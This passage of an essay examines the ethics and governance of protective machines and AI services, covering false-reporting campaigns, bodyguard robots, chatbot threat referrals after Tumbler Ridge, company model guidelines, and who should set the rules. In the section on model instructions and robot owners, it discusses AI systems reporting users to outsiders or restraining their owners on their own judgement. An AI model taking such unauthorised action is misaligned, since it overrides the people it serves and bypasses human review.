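Suppose attackers report 500 of B's harmless posts, and reviewers wrongly remove 1 in 100. B loses five posts and may get five strikes. One of Meta's help pages says that five strikes can lead to a 30-day restriction on posting, while another says ten. The Oversight Board noticed this contradiction in the bullseye case. The attack works best on people who post often, because old posts rarely earn strikes. Attackers can also target a single post. If each of 50 reports led to its own independent review with the same error rate, the chance that at least one reviewer would remove the post would be about 40 per cent.

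In a false-reporting campaign, A attacks B and then reports her as the aggressor. When the platform acts on the reports, it adds to the harm A has done, and its records then show B as the repeat offender. Such a campaign can achieve more when the platform relies more on users' reports, as Meta has done since January 2025.

Some defences take little effort. A platform can treat many reports of one post as a single report, and it can trust people less if their earlier reports were false. It can also have several reviewers judge each post. If three reviewers each make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and the majority decides, B can expect to lose 0.15 posts out of 500 instead of five. Meta has a system that sends cases back for a majority vote, though it chooses them by factors such as how widely a post is spreading. But a friendly use of a slur may mislead all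 three reviewers in the same way, and A's followers will pick those posts to report.

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act also covers false reports. After a warning, platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The word "manifestly" protects people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong. This matters because victims will stop reporting if a mistake can count against them. But the rule misses cases where 500 followers each report one post, because none of them has reported frequently. To catch A, the platform has to look for a pattern across accounts, such as a burst of reports from his followers shortly after he names B. Until someone has checked the reports, the platform should hold back any strikes against B, but still immediately remove anything that looks like a serious threat.

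## Machines that serve one of the two people

Suppose B, the person under attack in the lobby, bought the robot as a bodyguard. She will expect it to put her first, but A and the receptionist, C, have not agreed to that. Whether the robot may favour her depends on whether she has a special permission to harm others in her own defence and whether she can pass that permission to a machine.

### Permission to favour oneself

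Agent-relative prerogatives were first proposed to explain why people needn't make large sacrifices for strangers. Samuel Scheffler argued in 1982 that people may give their own interests extra weight, so B may keep her leg even if losing it would save two strangers' legs. Shelly Kagan objected that if B may favour herself when deciding whether to help, it is hard to see why she may not do so when deciding whether to harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several writers on self-defence, including Nancy Davis, Quong and Lazar, accept that she may favour herself in both cases.

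Quong treats the prerogative as a separate justification for harming someone, alongside liability and lesser evil. Lazar makes it part of the lesser-evil justification. In his account, people have a duty to give their family and friends extra weight, and that weight affects which evil is the lesser one.

The prerogative matters most when the person posing the threat is innocent. Suppose A is in psychosis and will do B 100 units of harm, and the only way to stop him does him 120. On Otsuka's view A isn't liable, so harming him needs a lesser-evil justification. If that justification requires preventing at least twice the harm one does, the defender would have to prevent 240 units but would prevent only 100. But if B may count harm to herself three times, her 100 becomes 300 and she may defend herself. On Lazar's view her brother may defend her too, but a passing stranger may not.

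A has the same prerogative because he is also innocent. On these views, he may fight back, and neither wrongs the other.

### Handing the permission to a machine

Bazargan, now writing as Bazargan-Forward, argues in *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy* (2018) that a person can transfer their prerogative by authorising somebody else to act on it, which lets the proxy do what would otherwise be wrong. This is plausible in simple cases. If B's arms are pinned and she asks a stranger to press the button that would save her, it seems odd that she would be permitted to press it but the stranger wouldn't.

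The transfer looks even easier with a machine. When B fires a gun, the choice is hers, so the gun needs no prerogative of its own. A robot that she steers by remote control is much the same. A robot is less like a gun when it chooses the response itself while she is asleep, following an instruction she gave months ago to keep her safe.

There are two good reasons to resist the transfer in that case. First, a prerogative is plausible largely because it would be too much to ask B to give up her own life or limbs. A robot loses nothing by standing back, although B may still lose a great deal. Second, if A and B both own robots, each machine may injure the other's innocent owner, and whoever bought the better machine wins. People who didn't know whether they would be A or B would do better with robots that would not inflict 120 units of harm to prevent 100.

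German law recognises something like the prerogative, but only as an excuse. Under section 35 of the Criminal Code, a person may escape punishment for an unlawful act if they did it to avert a danger to their own life, limb or liberty, or to that of a relative or someone close to them. A guard who met the client last week would struggle to show that he is close to her, as would the company that operates her robot.

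### Bodyguards and lawyers

Impartialists think a machine should favour nobody because it has no life of its own to protect and loves nobody. But human bodyguards and lawyers favour their clients because it is their job, even if they don't love them, and most people think that is acceptable.

Those jobs allow less partiality than the comparison suggests. A bodyguard may stay beside a client even if a stranger across the street is in greater danger, but may not pull a passer-by into the path of a bullet. A lawyer may argue for a guilty client and keep the client's secrets, but may not forge evidence. The lawyer's partiality is also easier to accept because the other side has a lawyer too and a judge decides, whereas nobody in the lobby is there to decide between A and B.

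So a bodyguard robot may favour its owner, B, when deciding whom to help, which was the prerogative's original purpose. If B faces 10 units of harm and a stranger faces 15, and the robot can reach only one of them, it may go to B. But it should count the harm it does to A or C exactly as a robot belonging to the building would. Even when helping, it should favour B only up to a limit, since it is hard to defend a robot that protects its owner from a slap while somebody is murdered next to her.

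### When the owner is the aggressor

Suppose A owns the robot and attacks B, who hits back in self-defense. A robot that simply stops anyone who strikes its owner would restrain B, and A could keep hitting her.

As a culpable attacker, A has no permission to fight back, so he has no such prerogative to pass on to the robot. Third parties may intervene only on the victim's side. Even someone who thinks prerogatives transfer freely should therefore want the robot to let B fight back.

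A keeps some claim to protection. If he slaps B and she reaches for a gun, shooting him would be disproportionate, and the robot may shield him. The case is harder if A insults B in the hope that she will swing at him and give the robot an excuse to hurt her. Ferzan argues that a provocateur loses the right to defend himself against the response he predicted, though not against anything worse. Lisa Hecht points out that, oddly, on this view someone whose insult predictably provokes a lethal attack may not defend his life, while someone who throws a punch and meets a lethal response may. The robot can avoid some of this difficulty by stepping between them, which protects B without carrying out A's plan.

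Whether the robot must also restrain its owner, A, is a separate question. Cécile Fabre argues that we have a duty to defend innocent people against culpable attackers, at least if the burden on the defender isn't too great. Restraining A would be almost no burden to a robot, so on this view it should restrain him. A can reply that he trusted the robot to protect him. Being harmed by someone with a special duty to protect you, such as a parent or a police officer, is plausibly a graver wrong than being harmed by a stranger, and the same may be true of being wrongly seized by your own bodyguard robot.

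This is a reason for the robot to be surer before it acts. In the earlier formula, with an aggressor's harm weighted at 0.25, doubling the weight of harm to a wrongly held owner raises the required confidence from 43 to 60 per cent. But owners should not be exempt altogether, because B's safety would then depend on which of the two people had bought the robot.

### When the victim refuses help

B may also tell the robot to leave A alone. Several philosophers think defenders must respect a valid refusal, but for different reasons. Fabre holds that the right to use force against an attacker belongs first to the victim, and others may use force only if she transfers that right to them. Clark thinks A is liable to defensive force because of B's rights, so B can restore A's protection by refusing help. Jonathan Parry appeals to the objection to paternalism: nobody may act for another person's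 good against that person's will. On his view, if B doesn't want to be rescued, the benefit to her can't justify hurting A.

Fabre's view fits the German requirement of at least presumed consent. Hefendehl explains that a helper exercises the victim's right on the victim's behalf and has no separate right. The robot can therefore act on presumed consent if B is unconscious, but not if she clearly refuses help.

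Critics reply that B's refusal isn't decisive, because her life has value for everybody and wrongdoing may be bad in itself or even for the person who does it. Parry doubts that such reasons are strong enough to justify harming someone. A better reason to override B would be that A is likely to attack somebody else next.

Refusals are more complicated when there are several victims. In one example, a father is beating his five adult children, and four of them refuse help. Most people would still rescue the fifth. Parry argues that the rescuer should leave out the benefit to those who refuse and ask whether the remaining benefit is enough to justify the rescue.

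If the robot doesn't count harm to victims who refuse its help, their refusal can protect a bystander while leaving A open to harm. Suppose A is attacking B and two colleagues, each of whom faces 10 units of harm, and the robot can reach A only by shoving C, a bystander, which does her 9 units of harm. If harming C requires preventing at least twice as much harm, the robot needs to prevent 18 units, so protecting all three victims, which prevents 30, justifies the shove. If two of them refuse help, only 10 units count, and the robot must not shove C. It could still do A 5 units of harm to protect the remaining victim if it could reach him another way. The drawback is that the two refusals leave the third victim without protection.

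### Refusals under pressure

All these views concern valid refusals, but in partner violence a refusal may not be valid. For example, a household robot might see A hitting his wife, B, who shouts that everything is fine and the robot should go away. She may be saying so because A is standing over her.

B may also mean it when she refuses help. She may know that A becomes more violent after outsiders step in, or that she will lose her home if he is arrested. Evidence from policing is a reason to take such fears seriously. In the late 1980s, police in Milwaukee randomly chose whether to arrest or only warn suspects in minor domestic violence cases. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Harris followed up the victims 23 years later and found that those whose partners had been arrested were 64 per cent more likely to have died than those whose partners had been warned, mostly from causes other than murder,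 such as illness. The experiment can't show that a robot's intervention would do similar damage, but a policy of always overriding refusals could harm the people it is meant to protect.

Suppose that overriding B's genuine refusal would do her 20 units of harm, and that respecting a coerced one would leave her to suffer 10. The robot should then intervene only if the chance that her refusal is coerced is above 67 per cent, or higher still once it counts the harm to A. If A is strangling her and she would probably die, so that 1,000 units are at stake instead of 10, a 2 per cent chance is enough. A robot that can't tell whether B is speaking freely should therefore generally respect her refusal of force in a scuffle and ignore it when her life is in danger.

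The robot can also improve its estimate of q. It could ask B when A is out of the house, or let her choose in advance what it should do if she later tells it to stop. That only works if B controls the choice, not the account holder, since A may have bought the robot and may read its logs. Even if the robot refuses to hold anyone by force, it can still block A or save a recording that only B can open.

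### The user who threatens someone else

Chatbots raise the question of loyalty differently, because the aggressor is the customer. User A tells an assistant that he plans to hurt B, who may never have heard of the company that runs it.

Courts have faced this problem with therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable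 care to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The judges based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

California's legislature later narrowed the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

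An AI company is only partly like a therapist. It hasn't examined A or agreed to treat him, and it has too many users to know them individually. But it may hold a complete record of what he wrote, which few therapists do. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it sent conversations in which users planned to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI said it might refer the case to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. This distinction resembles the one about refusing help, since people have more say over risks to themselves than over risks to B. It is less convincing when someone in a suicidal crisis can't choose freely.

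### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Investigators found a link between the attack on the local secondary school and ChatGPT (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). In September the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. No court has tested these claims or applied a duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

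If the allegation is right, about eight months passed between the flag and the shooting. This suggests that imminence is a poor test for a referral. Imminence makes sense as a limit on force, because a defender who can wait usually should, but the police have more options the earlier they hear about a danger. They can talk to the person or the family, or look for guns. A credible threat that is months away might justify talking to A, though never holding him.

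Under the policy OpenAI published eleven weeks after the shooting, notifying the police of an imminent and credible risk is no longer optional. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. They go further than California's rule for therapists, which requires an identifiable victim. A rule like that could easily miss a person planning to attack a school. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI added that it had improved the model's ability to notice risks that emerge only gradually.

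In October OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals have risen or how many were justified. A first safety report, covering the second half of the year, is due in early 2027. For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that in urgent cases OpenAI now contacts the authorities much more often than they contact it.

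OpenAI has been less forthcoming about Tumbler Ridge itself. According to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the chat history. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order to give documents to the province's privacy commissioner. The company may have good legal reasons to resist these demands, but the documents might show whether its old threshold was too high or its staff misapplied it.

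Laws cover only parts of the problem. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but doesn't require them to report threats against others. In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. That duty would fit A's case well, but it is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

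### What the companies tell their models

The company's staff decide whether to refer a case to the police. The model works under separate instructions, and the two best-known documents that set out such instructions are fairly similar.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, ranks whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic's first, then those of businesses that build products with Claude, then users'. The ranking is not strict, and other people's interests still matter. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it, and it may stay wary of him for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm,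 but to limit how far it steps in uninvited to prevent harm. For now, it wants Claude to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation. It accepts that reporting serious wrongdoing might be right in principle, but doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement and thinks the consequences of mistakes would be serious.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also rank instructions, placing the company's own rules above those of developers and users. Under the spec, if someone is in immediate danger, the assistant should offer safety information and encourage the user to get help. If the user is planning harm, the assistant should raise the problem and be willing to talk, but it should not accuse the user, threaten to involve the police, or try to prevent the harm by other means.

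Neither company explicitly asks its model to give an aggressor's interests less weight. The assistant won't help A with his plan, but it still treats him as someone worth talking to. The companies differ mainly in that Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and OpenAI more on specific rules. Both leave it to humans to decide whether to report A, which seems right while models can't check anything outside the conversation. But A may not realise that while he confides in a patient assistant that never mentions the police, software passes his words to a reviewer who may call them.

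### For and against telling the police

The argument for referral is that B can't protect herself from a threat she doesn't know about, and the company may be the only one that can warn anybody. If A is planning to kill her, he has little ground to complain about his privacy. Lawyers have a stronger duty of confidentiality than any chatbot company, yet the American Bar Association's model rules let them disclose a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

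The privacy of other users is a better objection. To find A, a company has to scan the conversations of people who threaten nobody, and their interests count in full. heise online asked OpenAI whether this meant scanning every conversation (*OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*). OpenAI's later policy describes automated systems that analyse users' content at scale. Scanning by software is less intrusive than reading by people, but that may not do much to reassure somebody asking about an illness or an affair.

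Referrals will also sometimes be wrong, as they are with any rare danger. A may be writing a crime novel or venting about his boss, and armed officers at his door could harm him far more than a ban would. A malicious person could also cause a false referral on purpose, such as an ex-partner who knows A's password and types a murder plan into his account. Reviewers should therefore check for signs that somebody else was using the account before they make a referral, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

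The remaining drawback is that users may become less candid. In a 2014 study of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients stopped talking about threats or therapists stopped asking about them. This is one estimate from a different setting, but the same mechanism could apply to chatbots.

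Suppose 100 people who would otherwise attack someone confide in a chatbot, and talking to it dissuades 10 of them, leaving 90 attacks. If the company refers the other 90 people to the police, who stop a fifth of them, 72 attacks remain. But anyone who keeps quiet for fear of the police gets neither the conversation nor the referral. Referral therefore prevents more attacks unless more than 64 of the 100 keep quiet. If the police stop only one in twenty, the benefit disappears if about 31 keep quiet. The real numbers are unknown, and this calculation leaves out the much larger group of harmless people who might lose somebody to talk to about violent thoughts.

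Ending the conversation has a similar drawback. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and to pause their accounts if this happens repeatedly. This is far milder than a police visit, but A can move to another chatbot, and then nobody will be trying to dissuade him. Ending the chat protects B only if the conversation was making A more dangerous.

Therapists deal with part of the problem by telling patients at the start when they would break confidentiality. A chatbot could give a similar warning when a conversation turns to violence, explaining once, without accusing the user, that staff may review threats against other people. Some dangerous users would stop talking, but harmless users would know the risk of continuing.

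The other gap is that OpenAI's policy mentions telling the police, parents and a contact chosen by the user, but not B, the person under threat. In Tarasoff's case, the police heard about the danger, but nobody warned her, and she was killed. A company often won't know who B is or how to reach her, and a clumsy warning could frighten someone who was never in danger. But when A names a partner he lives with, she may be the best judge of whether a police visit would make her safer. Whoever receives the referral should try to speak to her alone before confronting him, unless there is no time.

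## Who should set the priorities, and by what procedure

OpenAI's managers decided when to tell the police about a user, and Mithril Defense's managers decided when a school drone may ram a gunman. Legislatures, courts, police and school authorities, owners or the general public could make such rules instead. Whoever makes them needs to understand what the machine does and how often it errs, answer to the people the rules affect, and treat similar cases the same way. They also need to protect unpopular people, because few people will defend attackers, and harmless people who resemble attackers may have few defenders too.

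| Who decides | Competence | Accountability | Consistency | Protection of unpopular people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can call experts, but knows little about particular machines | Elections | One rule for a whole state or city, until the next vote | Weak without constitutional rights |
| Courts | Good on rights, weaker on error rates | Published reasons and appeals | Good, but slow to develop | Best of the six |
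| Police or school authority | Knows the place and its usual incidents | Indirect, through elected officials | Varies by district | Weak |
| Company | Knows the machine best | Mostly lawsuits and lost customers | Same rule everywhere, but it can change overnight | Depends on publicity |
| Owner | Knows the building | Mostly lawsuits | Varies by owner | Very weak if the owner is a party to the dispute |
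| Public, by vote or panel | Depends on what people learn first | Voters answer to nobody | Sensitive to wording | Weak in a vote, better in a panel that must give reasons |

Courts usually act only after somebody has been hurt. In the United States, police officers also escape liability unless they broke a "clearly established" right. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari describe a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that officers may not do this to somebody lying down, but the judges thought that case was too different to clearly establish his right. Every new type of robot will give officers another chance to argue that no earlier case is similar enough.

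Police departments sometimes make these decisions themselves by buying equipment. Isaacs and colleagues report that New York's police used money from seized property to acquire two kinds of robot without a council vote. They want legislatures to authorise only narrowly defined robots, so that the police need new permission for a model that can do more. That seems right for machines that use force, though requiring it for every new bomb-disposal robot would waste time.

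### San Francisco changes its mind

California already has a similar requirement: state law makes police departments list certain equipment, including grenades and armoured vehicles, and get explicit approval to use it. Because of this law, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, considered lethal robots in late 2022. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reports that the police wanted to be able to send in robots with explosives to "contact, incapacitate or disorient" dangerous suspects when lives were at risk, much as the Dallas police had done. According to the article, they had no plans to fit the robots with guns.

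On 29 November the supervisors voted 8–3 in favour. They had amended the proposal so that officers first had to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these wouldn't work, and only a few senior officers could authorise a lethal robot. The police chief, William Scott, called this a last resort in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Allowing SFPD to Deploy Robots* reports that Mayor London Breed defended the policy the next day. Civil liberties groups had objected strongly.

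The following Monday, the three supervisors who had voted no joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall. One of them, Dean Preston, argued that the public had had too little time to comment. Another supervisor, Gordon Mar, switched sides, and POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) quotes him as "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities. On 6 December the board banned lethal robots for now and sent the question back to a committee. Fortune reports a unanimous vote for the equipment policy containing the ban, while San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* reports an 8–3 vote for the ban, perhaps counting a separate vote. The revised policy, which let police keep using robots to inspect dangerous scenes, still needed one more vote to take effect.

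Some officials complained that nothing of substance had changed in a week, and they were right, because the robots, the law and the risk to officers were the same. The supervisors were inconsistent but fairly accountable, since residents objected and got a different rule before anyone had died under the first one.

The public pressure also favoured the people a robot might have killed, which is evidence against the idea that voters always neglect aggressors. But the protesters seem to have feared militarised policing more than they cared about gunmen, and the same city might vote differently a week after a massacre. Isaacs and colleagues worry that if a ban stopped police from using a robot that could have saved many lives, legislators might rush to drop the limits altogether.

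The same state law produced a different result in Oakland, where the police wanted robots armed with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

### Paying for school drones

LaGrone's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (2026) reports that Florida was the first state to fund and test drones inside schools. The legislature approved the money, and the education commissioner then announced the three districts that would take part (WIOD, *Florida School Drone Pilot Program Targets Active Shooters*, 2025). When News4JAX reported the second grant in late July (*Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M*, 2026), the education department had not said whether more districts would get drones.

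Georgia's legislature approved about $550,000, according to Blad. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 488* (2026), the state's education department "may establish" a pilot programme. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, and nobody in either chamber voted against it, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *LA SB488* (2026). A US House committee has urged the Justice Department to let schools spend some federal safety grants on non-lethal, American-made drones, which those grants don't normally cover.

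These votes were mostly about whether schools may have drones and who pays for them, rather than when a pilot may pepper-spray a fifteen-year-old. The public account of the rules for using force comes from the company's chief executive. Legislators would find it hard to vote against protecting children from gunmen, so a 90–0 vote is little evidence of whether anyone considered false alarms. If a state pays for a machine that uses force on pupils, its legislature should at least decide when it may do so.

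Pupils are also the people most likely to be hit by mistake, and most of them are too young to vote. Parents can speak for them, and KGTV's *A new school in Colorado is introducing a drone-based safety system* (2026) reports that some raised concerns when a new Colorado school adopted the drones. But parents probably find it easier to imagine their child as the victim than as the suspect.

### State limits on armed robots in 2026

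The most advanced state bill is in Massachusetts. Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026) reports that the House voted 155–1 in May 2026 to ban armed robots and to stop people from using any robot to threaten, harass or "physically restrain" somebody. Police would be exempt in some circumstances, such as bomb disposal and imminent threats. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) adds that police would need a warrant where the constitution requires one and would have to report regularly on their robots. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue. On 20 July the bill was still before a Senate committee, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July.

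On its face, this bill would outlaw the robot's hold on A in the lobby. A human guard could still pull A off B and hold him, but the building's robot could only warn him, call for help and perhaps get in his way. The bill therefore puts A's freedom from private machines ahead of some of B's safety. That may be sensible while robots make many mistakes, but it would be a poor choice if they came to make fewer than guards do.

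California's legislature unanimously passed a ban on armed robots in 2024. The ban had no exception for the police (POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones*, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too restrictive for law enforcement. A later bill that exempted government agencies died in February 2026, according to BillTrack50. A New York proposal would bar civilians from arming robots or using them to restrain people, but would exempt the police and the military (Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*).

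Banning civilians from having armed robots is popular and fairly easy. Deciding what to allow the police, who are the most likely to use a robot against an aggressor, is harder, and legislators have mostly responded by exempting them.

### Forty million answers about self-driving cars

In June 2016 a team based at MIT put a question of this kind to people around the world, through an online game about a self-driving car that is about to crash and can't save everyone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that the game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players saw who would die if the car stayed on course and who would die if it swerved, then chose between the two outcomes. The game varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, their social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers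 then estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared.

Players most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also moderately preferred to save people crossing legally over jaywalkers. This preference was about equally strong in all three cultural clusters the researchers identified, though players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. The game included criminals only as extra characters to make it less repetitive. Players spared them less often than any other human character and less often than dogs, but more often than cats.

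Neither result supports giving aggressors less protection. The "criminal" is somebody in the car or on the road who poses no threat to the others. At best, the players were judging what he deserved, and at worst they disliked him. A jaywalker has at least done something relevant to the accident, but he mainly endangers himself. A robot that took its priorities from these answers would give less protection to a burglar being beaten up in the lobby, an error that a rule about present conduct avoids.

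A designer also can't derive weights from the players' answers, because votes on choices between one person and another show how many players have a preference, but not how strong it is. Suppose every player thought a jaywalker's life counted 99 per cent as much as anyone else's. In every choice between one jaywalker and one law-abiding pedestrian, all the players would kill the jaywalker, and a designer who looked only at the votes might conclude that jaywalkers counted for nothing.

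The format may have created some of the preferences too. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the game forced people to choose between lives even if they didn't want to. When they changed the format so that people could ask for equal treatment, most did. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their players were self-selected and that the game removed all uncertainty about who the characters were. In Valley News' *Self-driving cars will have to decide who should live* (2018), Awad says that officials only need to be aware of the results, not obey them, so that they can anticipate the public's reaction after an accident.

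### The German commission

Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They held five plenary meetings, heard outside experts and published 20 rules in June 2017 in their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*.

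Rule 9 of Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving bars a car from distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids trading one victim off against another, though a general program that reduces the number of injuries may be acceptable. A person's role in creating the danger can still matter, because the rule forbids sacrificing people who aren't involved in creating traffic risks for the sake of those who are.

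In the lobby case, this strongly protects C, the receptionist, because she did nothing to create the danger. It gives less guidance about A and B. A car's passenger helps to create a risk just by travelling, much like McMahan's careful driver, but the commission concludes only that the car may not save him by harming a bystander, not that his life counts for less. An attacker has a weaker claim than a careful passenger, but giving his interests less weight would need a separate argument.

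The commissioners' reason for allowing cars to minimise injuries is more useful here. They compare it to vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. They allow it only if the program reduces the risk to every road user equally. Suppose a robot prevents 0.10 units of harm a year from attacks for each of a building's 100 tenants. Its mistaken holds cause 90 of them 0.02 units of harm each, but the software misreads the other ten more often and causes them 0.12 each. The robot leaves 90 tenants better off by 0.08 and ten worse off by 0.02, so it would fail the commission's test even though it would probably win a tenants' vote by 90 to 10.

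The commissioners couldn't agree on whether a car should save as many people as possible when several lives are already in danger, and they asked for more research. They also wrote in Rule 8 that nobody can program a real choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical dispute.

Awad and colleagues point out that the ban on using age clashes with the public's wish to save children, and they warn of a backlash the first time a car obeys the ban. The commission protected unpopular people better than the game's players did, but voters could not remove its members. Two members came from carmakers and none from a pedestrians' organisation, so it is reassuring, and slightly surprising, that rule 9 protects pedestrians from passengers and not the other way round.

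### Asking the public about language models

AI companies have tried a middle way, in which members of the public help write the rules. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The organisers chose them to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. The participants used a website called Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's suggestions.

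Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike and favours statements that every group supports. It scores each statement by roughly multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. A statement accepted by 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another scores 0.36, while one accepted by 70 per cent of both scores 0.49. This scoring keeps a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it also tends to remove the hardest questions. The final document left out both a suggestion that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

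About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The rest put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each set of principles, and the model trained on the public's set showed less social bias in tests while doing about as well at language and mathematics. The company later made a small change to the constitution of Claude 3, one of its commercial models, by adding a principle on disability rights.

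Others have consulted people in more countries. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contested requests, and compared their views with its Model Spec. Their views mostly matched the Spec, and where they didn't, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others. Anthropic again wrote its January 2026 constitution itself, with comments from outside experts. In all these projects, the company asked the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

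None of these panels was a good way to hear from people a system had restrained or reported. OpenAI made a little over 200 police referrals in a quarter, out of hundreds of millions of users, so a random panel of 1,000 would almost certainly include nobody who had been referred. Polis can't protect a group if none of its members take part. A panel on aggressors and victims should deliberately invite people who have been attacked, people a system has wrongly accused, and some who did threaten somebody.

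### Should popularity decide anyone's weight?

The argument against setting priorities by people's preferences is that a right would protect people little if a majority could vote it away. If A's interests count for less because he is hitting B, he can restore their full weight by stopping, but he can do nothing if they count for less because most people dislike him. Ronald Dworkin made a related objection to counting people's preferences about how others should fare. If B and ten of her friends all want A to suffer, adding up preferences counts her side eleven times, although only she is in danger.

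Somebody has to set the priorities, and philosophers disagree about what they should be. Kamm would let a defender stop any number of fully culpable attackers, but McMahan wouldn't. Quong would ignore a mugger's partial excuse, while Bazargan would take it into account. A designer who picks one of these views imposes it on everyone the system affects. Jeremy Waldron argues that when people reasonably disagree about what rights there are, a vote at least gives each of them an equal say. Handing the choice to an expert commission wouldn't avoid the disagreement, because its members would also disagree and have to vote.

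Both arguments seem right, but about different questions. A majority shouldn't decide whether race, wealth or a criminal record may lower a person's weight, because the people who would lose usually have too few votes to prevent it. It is reasonable to vote on whether robots may hold people at all, or how sure they must be first, because these rules apply to everyone and any voter could end up as the person held or the person protected. Even then, the vote is fair only if mistakes don't fall mainly on a minority, as they did on the ten tenants.

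A vote at a tenants' meeting leaves out couriers and visitors, whom the robot is more likely to mistake for intruders. This is a reason for a state or country to set the basic rules, because more of the people affected can vote at that level.

### A division of labour

Legislatures should set the limits that no owner or company may cross. For the lobby robot, that means banning any discount based on identity, status or ownership, listing the kinds of force it may use, and requiring it to let go once the danger has passed. A statute probably shouldn't contain a weight such as 0.25, but it could require a robot to be at least 80 per cent sure before it holds anyone. That is about the threshold implied earlier by weights of 0.25 for aggressors and 5 for wrongly held people. Judges can strike down limits that violate rights and decide cases that legislators didn't foresee.

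As a starting point for police robots, Isaacs and colleagues suggest that rules restraining human officers, such as limits on how long they may detain someone, should usually apply to robots too. Being detained by a robot is no less unpleasant. Rules that give officers extra powers for their own safety, such as the power to pat someone down for weapons, mostly shouldn't apply. If a legislature allows robots to use force at all, Isaacs and colleagues would consider limiting it to cases where it replaces deadlier force and requiring a supervisor to approve each use before the weapon unlocks.

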